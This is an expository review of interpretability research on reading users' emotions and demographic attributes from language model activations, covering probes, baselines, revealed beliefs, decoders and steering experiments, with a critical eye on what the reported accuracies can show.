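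In a harder test, Reichman and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the 50 directions along which the activations for the rewritten sentences varied most. They then checked whether this small "emotional space" also fitted eight datasets of text written by people in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. The texts included tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

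The average direction for each emotion carried over well. Its cosine similarity to the direction from the rewritten sentences, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.83 and 0.94 depending on the model and language group. But linear probes that used this space to classify individual texts were right only 39 to 47% of the time. Both results can be true because averaging hundreds of fearful texts cancels out what is peculiar to each, while those peculiarities remain when a probe classifies a single text. The paper's abstract describes the probe performance as strong. It is well above chance, but the probes misclassified more than half of the texts, which matters to anyone who wants to know how a particular user feels.

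The results for the other languages were about as good as for English, though Reichman and colleagues found more distortion in the Hindi stories and German plays. They suspect that the models had seen little similar text in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations varied most along a direction that ran from anger and fear to happiness and excitement, which closely resembles valence. A direction resembling arousal ranked only fourth. Naming such directions takes some interpretation, but their order fits the finding that chatbots estimate valence much better than arousal.

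### Reading the user's emotion during the reply

Zhang and Zhong also tested how long a user's emotion stays readable while the model writes its answer. They had Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B reply to texts from their dataset, with up to 512 tokens per reply. They trained a probe to predict the emotion label of the user's message from the activations at a random point in the reply and the position of that point. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

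The probe may be able to detect the user's anger during the reply for simpler reasons than the model keeping track of it. The model can attend to the user's message every time it produces a token. The wording of the reply also contains clues, since a reply that begins "I'm so sorry" was probably written to someone who is upset. Zhang and Zhong suggest that anger and fear last because the model keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone. To find out how much the activations add, one could train a classifier on the words of the replies alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

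*From Encoding to Generation* found that activations matched the direction for the user's emotion less closely during the reply than during the user's message, with average similarity falling from 0.24 to 0.13. Similarity fell most for "furious" and "angry", which should last longest according to Zhang and Zhong, and rose for "grateful". This doesn't contradict Zhang and Zhong, because the two studies measured different things. A soothing reply doesn't resemble angry text, but it is a good sign that the user was angry, so a probe trained on replies can detect the anger even as the match with angry text weakens. A company that trained a probe on users' messages and then ran it on its chatbot's replies could easily conclude, mistakenly, that its angriest users had calmed down.

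The second study was small, with 20 replies per emotion, and its prompt cast the model as a medical assistant. Its labels also describe a whole situation, which the opening message may not reveal. For example, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" is labeled "furious".

### Probing compared with asking

Asking a model what emotion it detects is simpler than training a probe. Two of the studies tried both methods on the same models and texts, and the probe usually performed better, sometimes far better.

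| Model | Texts | Asked directly | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tweets (Di Palma and colleagues) | 21% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tweets (Di Palma and colleagues) | 45% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Reddit-style (Zhang and Zhong) | 58% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit-style (Zhang and Zhong) | 77% | 77% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Reddit-style (Zhang and Zhong) | 51% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reddit-style (Zhang and Zhong) | 79% | 81% |

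One interpretation is that the models' activations contain more information about emotion than their answers do. This does happen with other properties. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own answers about which capabilities a query calls for. The probes got all three parts of the label right for 94% of queries, while the model, given four worked examples, did so for 68%. The probes were right and the model wrong in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%.

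But the gap in the table can't simply measure hidden knowledge, because for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, it is 42 points on tweets and less than one on Reddit-style text. The main difference between the datasets is probably in the labels. Hashtags supplied the labels for the tweets, and a probe with 6,000 training examples can learn which kinds of tweet people tag as "love" and which as "joy". A model that is simply asked has to guess where the line falls. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that Di Palma and colleagues trained on the same tweets, reached 88%, slightly better than the best Llama probe. So most of the probe's advantage may come from having seen the labels, which doesn't require Llama's activations. Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its own score to 56%, which suggests that the score also depends on how the model is asked.

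On the Reddit-style text, the bias instead favored direct answers, especially those from Qwen models, because Qwen3-32B had produced the labels by answering the same prompt that Zhang and Zhong gave the smaller models. Zhang and Zhong also counted only answers in the correct format, which excluded about 6% of those from Llama 3.1 8B.

A fairer comparison would give the model as much information about the labels as the probe gets, or score both against writers' own reports. Until someone does this, a probe scoring much higher than the model is good evidence that the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but weak evidence that the model recognises an emotion and fails to report it. The distinction may not matter much for a practical monitor, because a probe can be useful even if its advantage comes entirely from training, but it matters a great deal for claims that chatbots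 know how their users feel without saying so.

### Emotion in the text and emotion in the user

The landlord message would be difficult for most of these probes. Ekman's six emotions don't include worry, so a probe trained on them would have to label it fear or miss it. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge that their categories leave out subtler states, and that they used only Reddit-style English text and single-turn conversations. They also acknowledge that it is circular to use Qwen models both to create the data and as the models tested. Di Palma and colleagues tested only general English text, and none from specialized fields such as healthcare. Maheswaran and Desarkar stopped at models with 9 billion parameters because of computing costs, and leading chatbots run on far more capable models. None of these emotion studies used real messages to a chatbot, in which people mostly want something done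 and mention their feelings in passing, if at all.

Even so, there is strong evidence that open models encode the emotion in a text in a form that a simple classifier can read. Several research groups, using different models, texts and classifiers, predicted emotion labels from activations far better than chance, and directions from one source partly transferred to others.

These datasets provide little evidence of whether models attribute the emotion in a text to the user. In most of the texts, one person writes about their own feelings, so the emotion in the text is also the writer's, and a probe can score well without distinguishing the two.

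Maheswaran and Desarkar came closest to separating them with EmoBench, a set of scenarios that typically involve more than one person. The model has to choose which of six options describes what a particular person feels. Llama 3.1 8B was right 26.5% of the time when it answered directly and 42.5% when it reasoned first, against about 17% for guessing. Telling it the cause of the emotion raised its accuracy with reasoning to 62%. Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that models represent emotions but can't reason with them well. But they didn't train probes on these scenarios, so it is also possible that the activations never linked the right emotion to the right person.

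A probe that is highly accurate on all of these datasets could still be wrong about the user's emotion. If a novelist pastes in a terrifying chapter and asks for help with the commas, the probe could output "fear" because of the chapter, even though the novelist isn't afraid.

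## Checking whether a probe reads more than the words

A probe that outputs "fear" for the novelist's chapter may be detecting what the model has inferred about the plot, or it may have learned that frightening texts contain words like "scream" and "blood". Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, uses the example "I am absolutely furious about this". A probe that labels this sentence angry may have detected anger or only the word "furious", and its accuracy would be the same either way.

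The probe may also be computing part of the answer itself, in which case its accuracy reflects its own training more than it reflects the model.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they trained the same probes on what they call a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary is given a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising the label for each word.

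A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses meaningless labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the network did nearly as well on the control task, its score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though even the linear one memorised a great deal.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks, which use random labels, isolate the probe's own contribution. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method compared, but a different test had suggested the opposite.

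Control tasks have a bigger limitation for emotion. Random labels break the link between the word "furious" and anger, so a control task can't show how much of the real score depended on that link. *From Encoding to Generation* shuffles the labels, which has the same limitation. To measure how much the words contribute, one has to keep the real labels and predict them without the language model.

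### Probes for age, gender, education and class

The clearest example of this check concerns facts about users other than their emotions. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, by training linear probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed what they found on a dashboard beside the chat.

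They had no real conversations with reliable labels for these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 imaginary ones. They typically asked for a conversation with a male user, for example, that reflected the user's gender. To check quality, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the finished text. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

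Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes. For the "reading" probes, they added "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) after the user's last message and took the activations at the final token. For the "control" probes, which they designed for steering and which are unrelated to control tasks, they took the activations at the end of the user's message. The reading probes were 94 to 98% accurate and the control probes 91 to 96%.

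Chen and colleagues argue that the probes don't simply pick up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. This argument is weak because the reading probes are applied to a token that is the same in every conversation. Accuracy therefore has to rise as later layers bring in information from earlier tokens, even if that information is only which words the user wrote.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much the words alone reveal by training a classifier on the same released conversations. The classifier used only counts of words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters, with less weight on very common ones, and had no access to Llama's activations or any other language model. Given only the user's turns, it was right 91 to 98% of the time, the same range as the published probes.

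### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg calls the score that simple features of the text already reach the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe's score can then be expressed as the share of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If U is 0, the probe does no better than the simple features. If U is negative, it does worse. If U is 1, it recovers everything that can be recovered from the input.

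Suppose a hypothetical emotion probe scores 0.80 on a dataset with a floor of 0.70 and a ceiling of 0.90, so U = 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. A second hypothetical probe scores 0.86 on a dataset with a floor of 0.85 and the same ceiling, so U = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The first probe gives better evidence that the model adds something to the words, even though its raw score is lower.

Garg's results for the user probes are below. U is calculated from the floor for the whole conversation, with the ceiling set to 1 because the true ceiling is unknown.

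| Attribute | Floor, whole conversation | Floor, user's turns | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading | U, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

These values of U exaggerate the difference between probe and floor. The headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so a difference of one or two points changes U a great deal. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison, in which every reading probe falls within the floor's 95% confidence interval and every control probe falls below the floor.

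A user model would have to be based on the user's words, since Llama has no other information about the user, and the audit doesn't count against Llama having one. But we would expect these accuracies whether Llama had inferred the user's age or its activations only recorded which words had appeared. Garg concludes that the accuracies "cannot establish a user model, not that the model lacks one".

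This problem comes mostly from the conversations, because their prompts asked for text that reflected the attribute. Some of the cues aren't about the user. When Garg trained the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. This split would be a better test of the probes because they would have more room to outperform the word classifier, but Garg gives no probe scores for it.

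Other published probes do much better by the same standard. One was trained to distinguish true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested on statements about Spanish–English translations. It scored 0.97 on the translation statements. The floor was 0.49, about what guessing gives, because word cues from the number statements were useless there.

Headroom can also disappear because the ceiling is low. The individual words of the landlord message reveal little about how the tenant feels, but the whole message is also ambiguous, so no probe could do very well on messages like it. A low score on them wouldn't mean that the model represents emotion badly. Garg found a clear example outside emotion, in small models trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data became noisier, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also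 fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the headroom that the probe recovered, if anything, rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

### How much emotion probes add

Emotion datasets are full of cue words, so they have the same problem as Chen and colleagues' conversations. *From Encoding to Generation* is one of the few emotion studies that report a suitable floor. Its word-frequency classifier scored 54.6% and its best probe scored 63.6%, so with a ceiling of 100%, U is 9.0/45.4, or about 0.20. The true ceiling must be lower, because even a perfect reader couldn't always tell whether a writer had chosen "angry" or "furious". The study doesn't estimate the ceiling, but if it were 75%, U would be 0.44.

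Most of the nine-point gain seems to come from the way the model processes words in context. Knowledge of synonyms could also help, since a language model has already learned that "tornado" resembles "hurricane", while a word-frequency classifier can't link the two unless both appear in its training texts. But averaged embeddings from the same model, which should already place similar words near each other, did no better than the word frequencies.

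The study also compared probes and word frequencies on pairs of emotions. The values of U below assume a ceiling of 100%.

| Pair | Words alone | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid or terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% | −0.03 |
| Angry or furious | 57.2% | 60.9% | 0.09 |
| Devastated or sad | 66.7% | 75.5% | 0.26 |
| Furious or grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% | 0.84 |

The probe adds most where the two emotions differ in valence. It adds nothing for fear and terror, though any method may struggle to distinguish that pair, since people often use the two words interchangeably.

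In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Google's Gemma 2 27B and checked at different layers whether their main axes matched people's ratings of the same emotions. For valence, the correlation was already 0.48 in the embeddings and rose to 0.72 about two-thirds of the way up the model. For arousal, it rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so the later layers improve the match much more for arousal than for valence. Hollowell treats the arousal result cautiously because it held only for the full set of emotions and only in late layers.

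Leaving out emotion words doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining words still help identify the emotion. Barenholtz removed every GoEmotions comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the total, and averaged word vectors still separated the emotions almost as well (0.78 to 0.81, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 before, where guessing gives 0.5). On the stories that don't contain the name of their emotion, the same kind of vectors identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time. Barenholtz gives a floor for these stories but no score for a language model probe, so U can't be calculated.

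### Test sets that leave headroom

A better test would make the words uninformative while leaving the feeling clear to a human reader. Keeman's AIPsy-Affect partly does this, with 192 short scenes that imply a strong emotion and a matched neutral version of each. In one scene, a man discovers that his brother has secretly emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, and the brother has co-signed the account. Both versions include the papers, the phone and the brother, and are nearly the same length.

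In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) had already tried 96 such pairs on six models. Probes told emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly. They also gave low scores to 24 vivid scenes without emotional content, so they weren't just detecting vivid writing. However, the emotional scenes contain more words like "died" and "violations", and the two versions score differently on a standard sentiment word list. Keeman checked the scenes with word lists and, for the larger set, a ready-made emotion classifier, but didn't train a word classifier on the scenes. Without that baseline, the perfect score is hard to interpret. The probes also reached it within roughly the first third of the layers, as one might expect if vocabulary were enough.

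Another of Keeman's results is more convincing. Probes trained on ordinary texts full of emotion words could distinguish eight emotions in the scenes without such words, scoring 0.81 to 0.94 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Words like "furious" can't explain those scores, but words for situations, such as "funeral", might if they appear in both sets.

Researchers could remove the remaining cues by combining the same sentences in different ways. Here is an invented example, in which each message consists of a sentence from the left followed by one from the top:

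| | "They approved it." | "They refused it." |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd been hoping for the transfer." | Pleased | Upset |
| "I'd been dreading the transfer." | Upset | Relieved |

Across the four messages, every word appears equally often in good news and bad news. If the messages are equally common, a linear classifier trained on word counts has to guess, which sets a floor of about 0.5 on accuracy. Almost any reader gets all four right, so the ceiling is close to 1. A more flexible classifier could memorise that "hoping" and "approved" together mean good news, so the test messages should use verbs that never appear in training. Sofroniew and colleagues' dosage test follows a similar principle by changing a number and keeping the rest of the message nearly constant.

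Testing the probe on negated statements can also help, if it was trained on plain ones. A word classifier that has learned "scared" from "I'm scared of him" will tend to misread "I can't say I was ever scared of him" as fearful. But people who write "I'm not worried" are sometimes very worried, so the labels for these messages need to come from the people who wrote them.

Tests with misleading cues can work in practice. *Structured but Silent*, the study of which capabilities a query calls for, included 220 queries whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. The probes got all three parts of the label right for only 60% of these queries, far below their score on ordinary ones. But on the part of the label that the wording was meant to disguise, they beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. That margin is stronger evidence that the probes detect more than word counts than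 their 94% on the easier set. If an emotion probe did equally well on messages like those about the transfer, that would be good evidence that it too detects more than word counts.

### Information the model may not use

Even when a probe beats a strong baseline, that doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *From Encoding to Generation* found that, while writing a reply, Llama 3.2 3B gave 1.89 times as much attention to emotion-related tokens as to the user's other tokens. This suggests that the model uses the emotional information, but attention measures where a model draws information from and doesn't show that the information changed the reply.

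A probe can also fall below its floor and still find a direction that affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues' control probes all scored below Garg's floors, yet they were better for steering than the reading probes. For each attribute, the researchers asked the chatbot 30 questions while pushing its activations towards opposite kinds of user, such as older adults and adolescents. GPT-4 then matched the replies to the kinds of user, correctly for 93 to 100% of questions with the control probes and 80 to 93% with the reading probes. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights once the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status.

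Garg's audit doesn't challenge these results, because it concerns only what can be concluded from the accuracies. But strong steering can make a model behave in ways it normally wouldn't, so a steering effect doesn't show that the chatbot uses the same direction without steering. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues address this with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect on the reply passes through a particular part of the model. They studied several open chatbots and report that the user model appears to influence replies. Their analysis covers gender, age, education and socioeconomic status, but not emotion.

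## Measuring what the model believes about the user

Suppose the tenant who wrote the landlord message is furious, but everything the chatbot writes afterwards fits someone calm. A probe that outputs "calm" is wrong about the tenant but matches the chatbot's estimate of the tenant's mood. It therefore predicts the chatbot's next replies better than a probe that outputs "angry".

Nearly all the probe scores in the earlier sections use labels that describe the person or the text. Even Chen and colleagues, who were looking for a user model, scored their probes against the kind of user each conversation was written to portray. Such labels are right for a company that wants to find distressed users, because it needs to know how they really feel. But explaining a chatbot's reply, or claiming that it recognised a feeling, requires labels that describe the model's assumptions about the user, including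 the mistaken ones.

Researchers call these assumptions beliefs, as shorthand for a pattern in behaviour. In this sense, a model believes a user is worried if its answers fit a worried user and would differ for a calm one.

### Revealed beliefs

The research organisation Transluce developed a way to get labels of this kind. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, describe a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model answers in euros, it has assumed that the user is French, or at least uses the euro, which the user never said. They use the term "revealed belief" for an assumption that shows up in the model's later answers.

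To measure one, they take a conversation *x* and add a follow-up question *zᵢ* whose answer depends on the attribute of interest. For nationality, the question might be where to renew a driving licence. The model produces an answer *yᵢ*, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the attribute the answer assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. In simplified form, the result is an average over *k* answers:

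p(a | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ J(a | yᵢ)

Here *J(a | yᵢ)* is the probability the judge gives to the value *a*, such as "Japanese", after reading the answer *yᵢ*. The revealed belief is the value with the highest average probability.

The follow-up question can bias the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female, regardless of who the user was. Models also make default assumptions, such as that the user lives in the United States. For their training data, Choi and colleagues therefore asked each question both with and without information about the user, and kept an example only if the information made the correct answer more likely.

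The same method could work for emotion. After the landlord message, the tenant might ask, "What should I do this evening?" A suggestion to try breathing exercises would reveal an assumption that the tenant is tense. "Write my diary entry for today" would be a less reliable test, because invented diary entries tend to be emotional anyway. Researchers would have to make the same request after emotionally neutral messages and compare the entries.

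### A decoder that answers questions about activations

Asking follow-up questions is slow and shows what a model assumed only after the model has answered. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to read the model's beliefs directly from its activations. The decoder is a second copy of the language model that receives the first copy's activations and a question in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

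The decoder was trained on invented examples covering 80 attributes. In one, the system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) includes the fact that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder gets the activations for the calorie question but not for the system prompt. Since the question contains nothing about exercise, the decoder can succeed only by using information the model has carried forward from the system prompt, or by guessing from the kind of question. Filtering left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 for the 70B version.

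The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots whose participants also filled in a survey about themselves. The cues in these conversations are subtle. Choi and colleagues found working follow-up questions only for gender, and only in the 8B model. They asked the model for an imaginary Wikipedia summary box about the user and, separately, an imaginary obituary, and kept a conversation only if both answers assumed the same gender.

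The decoder matched users' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' stated gender, which is the kind of probe researchers routinely use to find out what a model believes. The decoder would be a poor way to find out users' gender, but it is more useful for finding out what Llama assumes their gender to be.

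The decoder and the probe each had an advantage in this comparison. The decoder received activations from the user's last message, while the probe received only those from the five formatting tokens just before the reply. But only the probe had been trained on PRISM conversations. The filtering also removed conversations in which Llama's two answers disagreed, so the 73% applies only where Llama's assumption was stable enough to measure.

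Asking directly worked much worse for the larger model. On the same kind of conversation, Llama 3.1 70B named the user's gender correctly 26% of the time in its own words and 6% of the time when given options, while its decoder was right 47% of the time. All three are low, but the first two are too low to be honest guesses between two common answers. Llama 70B may be more likely to refuse to name a user's gender, since Choi and colleagues suggest that the smaller one wasn't trained well enough to refuse. They expect direct questions to become less reliable as models become more capable.

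These tests covered gender, age group, country, religion, occupation and similar facts, which rarely change during a conversation, but they did not cover emotion. A user's mood can change between messages, and a chatbot may be much more willing to name it than to name the user's gender. The Transluce study therefore provides a method for measuring a model's beliefs about emotion, but no evidence of how accurate those beliefs are.

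### Consistency and control

Choi and colleagues set two requirements for claiming to have found the user model. The first is consistency between the decoder's answers and the revealed beliefs. The second is control, which means that if researchers alter the activations until the decoder's answer changes from "female" to "male", the model's own later answers should change too.

To test whether they could control Llama's behaviour, they adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to give the new answer, then put the altered activations back into Llama and observed what it wrote. They compared a decoder that reads one middle layer with one that reads every layer, and found the two about equally good at reading beliefs. Steering with the single-layer decoder changed the decoder's answer but mostly didn't change Llama's behaviour. Steering with the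 all-layer decoder changed both for most of the attributes tested.

So a decoder can read a belief accurately and still be useless for changing it. The small steps probably altered features that the single-layer decoder relied on but Llama did not. If a company tries to correct a chatbot's impression of a user's emotions and checks the result with the same decoder, the check will pass whether or not the chatbot treats the user any differently.

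In another test, Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate method, not the decoder, to find small groups of neurons (14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea) that strongly influenced which country Llama assigned to a user. When they strengthened a group, Llama's answers moved towards that country, and the decoder's reports followed reasonably closely, although nobody had trained it on changes of this kind. This is better evidence that the decoder tracks something Llama uses. They acknowledge that passing both tests wouldn't single out one "true" user model, and that a language model may not contain anything so well defined.

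### Distilling a model's answers about its user

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 user attributes in three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Some attributes are demographic, such as gender and income, and others concern how the user approaches the chatbot, such as their trust in AI. One is perceived emotional state, which can be neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited.

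Holmov and colleagues used about 58,000 texts. Roughly 27,000 were real conversations with chatbots, and the other 31,000 were prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving, which supplied examples of hostile and deceptive users. None of the texts needed labels. After each text, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as which option best described their "apparent emotional baseline". They varied the wording, rotated the options so that each value appeared in every position, and averaged the model's probabilities. The result, *b*, is a set of probabilities over the six emotions.

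The next step was to compress these beliefs into a short list of numbers. Holmov and colleagues ran two copies of the model, which they call teacher and student. The teacher reads the conversation, and the student sees only the question about the user. A matrix *A* turns the teacher's activations *h* at the last token into a vector of 128 numbers, and a matrix *B* adds this vector to the student's activations:

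v = Ah

h′ₛ = hₛ + Bv

The student then answers the question, giving its own probabilities *b̂*. Training leaves both copies of the model unchanged and adjusts only *A* and *B*, to make this quantity small on average:

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b log(b / b̂)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and *D* is zero when the student's probabilities equal those the model gave after reading the conversation. In an invented example, the model puts 60% on "stressed" and 40% on "neutral" after the landlord message. A student given no information about the tenant might put 20% on "stressed" and 80% on "neutral", which gives a *D* of about 0.38. If the vector changes these to 55% and 45%, *D* falls to about 0.005. Because the student is not given the conversation, anything it gets right about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers.

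The vector is 32 times smaller than the activations it comes from, but it keeps most of the information a linear probe can extract from them. In Llama, probes on the vector identified the model's favoured answer 77% of the time, averaged over the 13 attributes, compared with 80% for probes on the full activations and 41% for probes on random vectors.

The bigger difference appeared when Holmov and colleagues tried to change the model's belief. They steered the model with the difference between the average vectors for two values, such as "male" and "female", and counted how often its answer about the user switched to the new value.

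| Model | Using the 128-number vector | Using raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The pushes were equally strong, so the advantage comes from their direction. But the test used the same kind of multiple-choice questions that the vector was trained to answer, which favors the vector over raw activations. The test is weaker evidence that the vector changes how the model treats a user in ordinary conversation, though Holmov and colleagues give examples of the vector changing a film recommendation and the main character of a story. When they steered one attribute in Llama, the answers about the other 12 also changed, 37% of the time on average. Anyone who steers a model towards believing that a user is sad should therefore check whether its beliefs about the user's gender or education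 have changed too.

This method and Transluce's define belief differently. Holmov and colleagues use the model's answers to questions about the user, but Choi and colleagues found such answers unreliable for gender in a large model. Refusals were rare in the three smaller models, below 5% on average for each. However, across different versions of a question, the models gave their most common answer only 72 to 78% of the time on average, so many of these "beliefs" depend on the question's wording. If a model answers that a user is stressed but gives advice suited to someone relaxed, the two methods will produce different results for what it believes. Nobody seems to have compared them on emotion.

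Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's assumption about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a harmful request.

### The default user

Surprisingly, only about a fifth of each vector was specific to the user, and the rest was the same for everyone. Holmov and colleagues treated the average vector as a default user and read its attributes with their probes. In all three models, the default was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, though the probes gave high confidence only to "well-meaning". The default partly reflects the conversations used to train the vectors, so it may differ for a chatbot with other kinds of users.

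A reading of "neutral" is hard to interpret when "neutral" is also the model's default. OLMo gave "neutral" as the user's emotional state for 82% of the texts. Some of these users presumably gave signs of being calm, while others gave no sign at all and the model used its default. The second group is the greater concern for a monitor meant to find distressed users. If a tenant's message raises the probability of "stressed" from 5% to 35%, the top answer can still be "neutral", so looking at the probabilities as well may help.

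### Probes trained on stated cues

Holmov and colleagues' most important result for emotion research concerns a common shortcut. Many researchers state the user's attribute in the prompt instead of finding conversations in which the model has formed a belief about it. Holmov and colleagues reproduced this shortcut by adding statements to the start of ordinary requests. For example, a user might say they had little money and then ask why people must file tax returns. They made 15,000 such messages, trained linear probes on the resulting activations, and tested the probes on natural conversations, using the model's own answers about each user as labels. They also trained probes on the model's beliefs about users in natural conversations and tested them on the constructed messages.

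| Model | Trained on stated cues, tested on stated cues | Trained on stated cues, tested on natural text | Trained on natural text, tested on stated cues | Trained on natural text, tested on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the attributes, and guessing gives about 0.34. **Probes that looked almost perfect on stated cues were barely better than guessing on natural text.**

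A probe could score well on the stated cues by recognising phrases, because each value of an attribute had only four phrasings and the test messages reused them with different requests. Some of the fall on natural text may also come from the change in labels. The correct answer is what the user said for the stated cues, and what the model answered for natural text. But the same change occurs when someone trains a probe on clear declarations and then uses it to find out what a chatbot assumes about real people.

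Emotion probes trained on sentences like "I'm absolutely furious" rely on the same shortcut. The scores above are averages, so the drop for emotion alone could be larger or smaller. Keeman also found that some emotion probes do transfer from explicit wording to scenes without emotion words. Still, a probe's accuracy on declared feelings is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the landlord message.

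### How small changes in wording affect the reading

An informal study from August 2026 tested which features of a message affect what a model believes about the user by changing one feature at a time. It started from 48 neutral messages on topics such as cooking, travel and work, and produced 520 pairs that differed only in a single feature, such as an emoji, some slang or a missing comma. The main model was Llama 3.2 3B, with probes for mood and for the four attributes that Chen and colleagues had studied.

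Explicit emotional wording had by far the largest effect on the mood probe, but adding one emoji also changed the mood reading in half of the relevant pairs. The emoji changed the socioeconomic status reading in a quarter of them and the gender reading in 15%, always from male to female. Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect. The pattern was much the same in three other models, although the effect sizes varied a lot.

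In one example, a user asked for advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The gender probe classified the user as male with a probability of 0.88. Adding an emoji changed the classification to female, with a probability of 0.90, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. With the emoji still in place, steering the activations back towards "male" removed the emphasis on anxiety.

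This is only one example, and steering along a gender direction may have changed other things too. But the result suggests that the reassurance came at least partly from a stereotype about women. Someone who saw only the two replies would probably conclude instead that the emoji had made the model think the user was more anxious. So to show that a reply depends on the user's inferred emotion, researchers need to check that it doesn't depend on inferred gender or age instead.

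The mood probe only partly separates the user's own emotion from the general tone of the conversation, though further checks suggested that the probes for the other attributes did relate to the user. The study measured changes in probe readings without using follow-up questions, so apart from the turbulence example, it doesn't show whether an emoji changes the mood the model assumes when it answers.

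### How beliefs change during a conversation

Most of this work measures the model's belief about the user only once, but a conversation can begin with a request for an email and end with an admission of despair. The little evidence on how fast a model's beliefs change comes from informal experiments on things other than emotion.

In one experiment, a new user took over partway through a conversation while probes on Llama 3.2 3B tracked the user's apparent age group. If the new user announced the change, the probes' reading switched almost at once. Otherwise, the switch took up to two more exchanges on average. The speed may be weak evidence about the model, however, because a probe that only followed the vocabulary would switch just as quickly. One of the test conversations, for example, moves from a teddy bear who might be a pirate to a memo about project deadlines. When asked directly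 for the user's age group, the same model answered "child" most of the time, whoever the user was.

Another experiment tested whether a model keeps a running record of the user. A probe could read the user's belief about a fact from the final token with 82% accuracy, compared with 58% for a classifier based on word frequencies. When the experimenter stopped the final token from drawing on the part of the conversation where the user had revealed the belief, the probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, while information about the fact itself stayed readable. The model seems to have looked up the user's earlier words when it needed them instead of storing a conclusion along the way. Attempts to change the model's behaviour by steering were inconclusive.

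If emotion works like this, a user's despair in an early message will affect a late reply only if the model goes back to that message. After a long conversation about something else, a monitor that reads only the latest tokens could then miss the despair, even though the model can still use the early message. Nobody has shown that this happens with emotion, but it would be easy to test by placing the same distressed message at different distances from the tokens the monitor reads.

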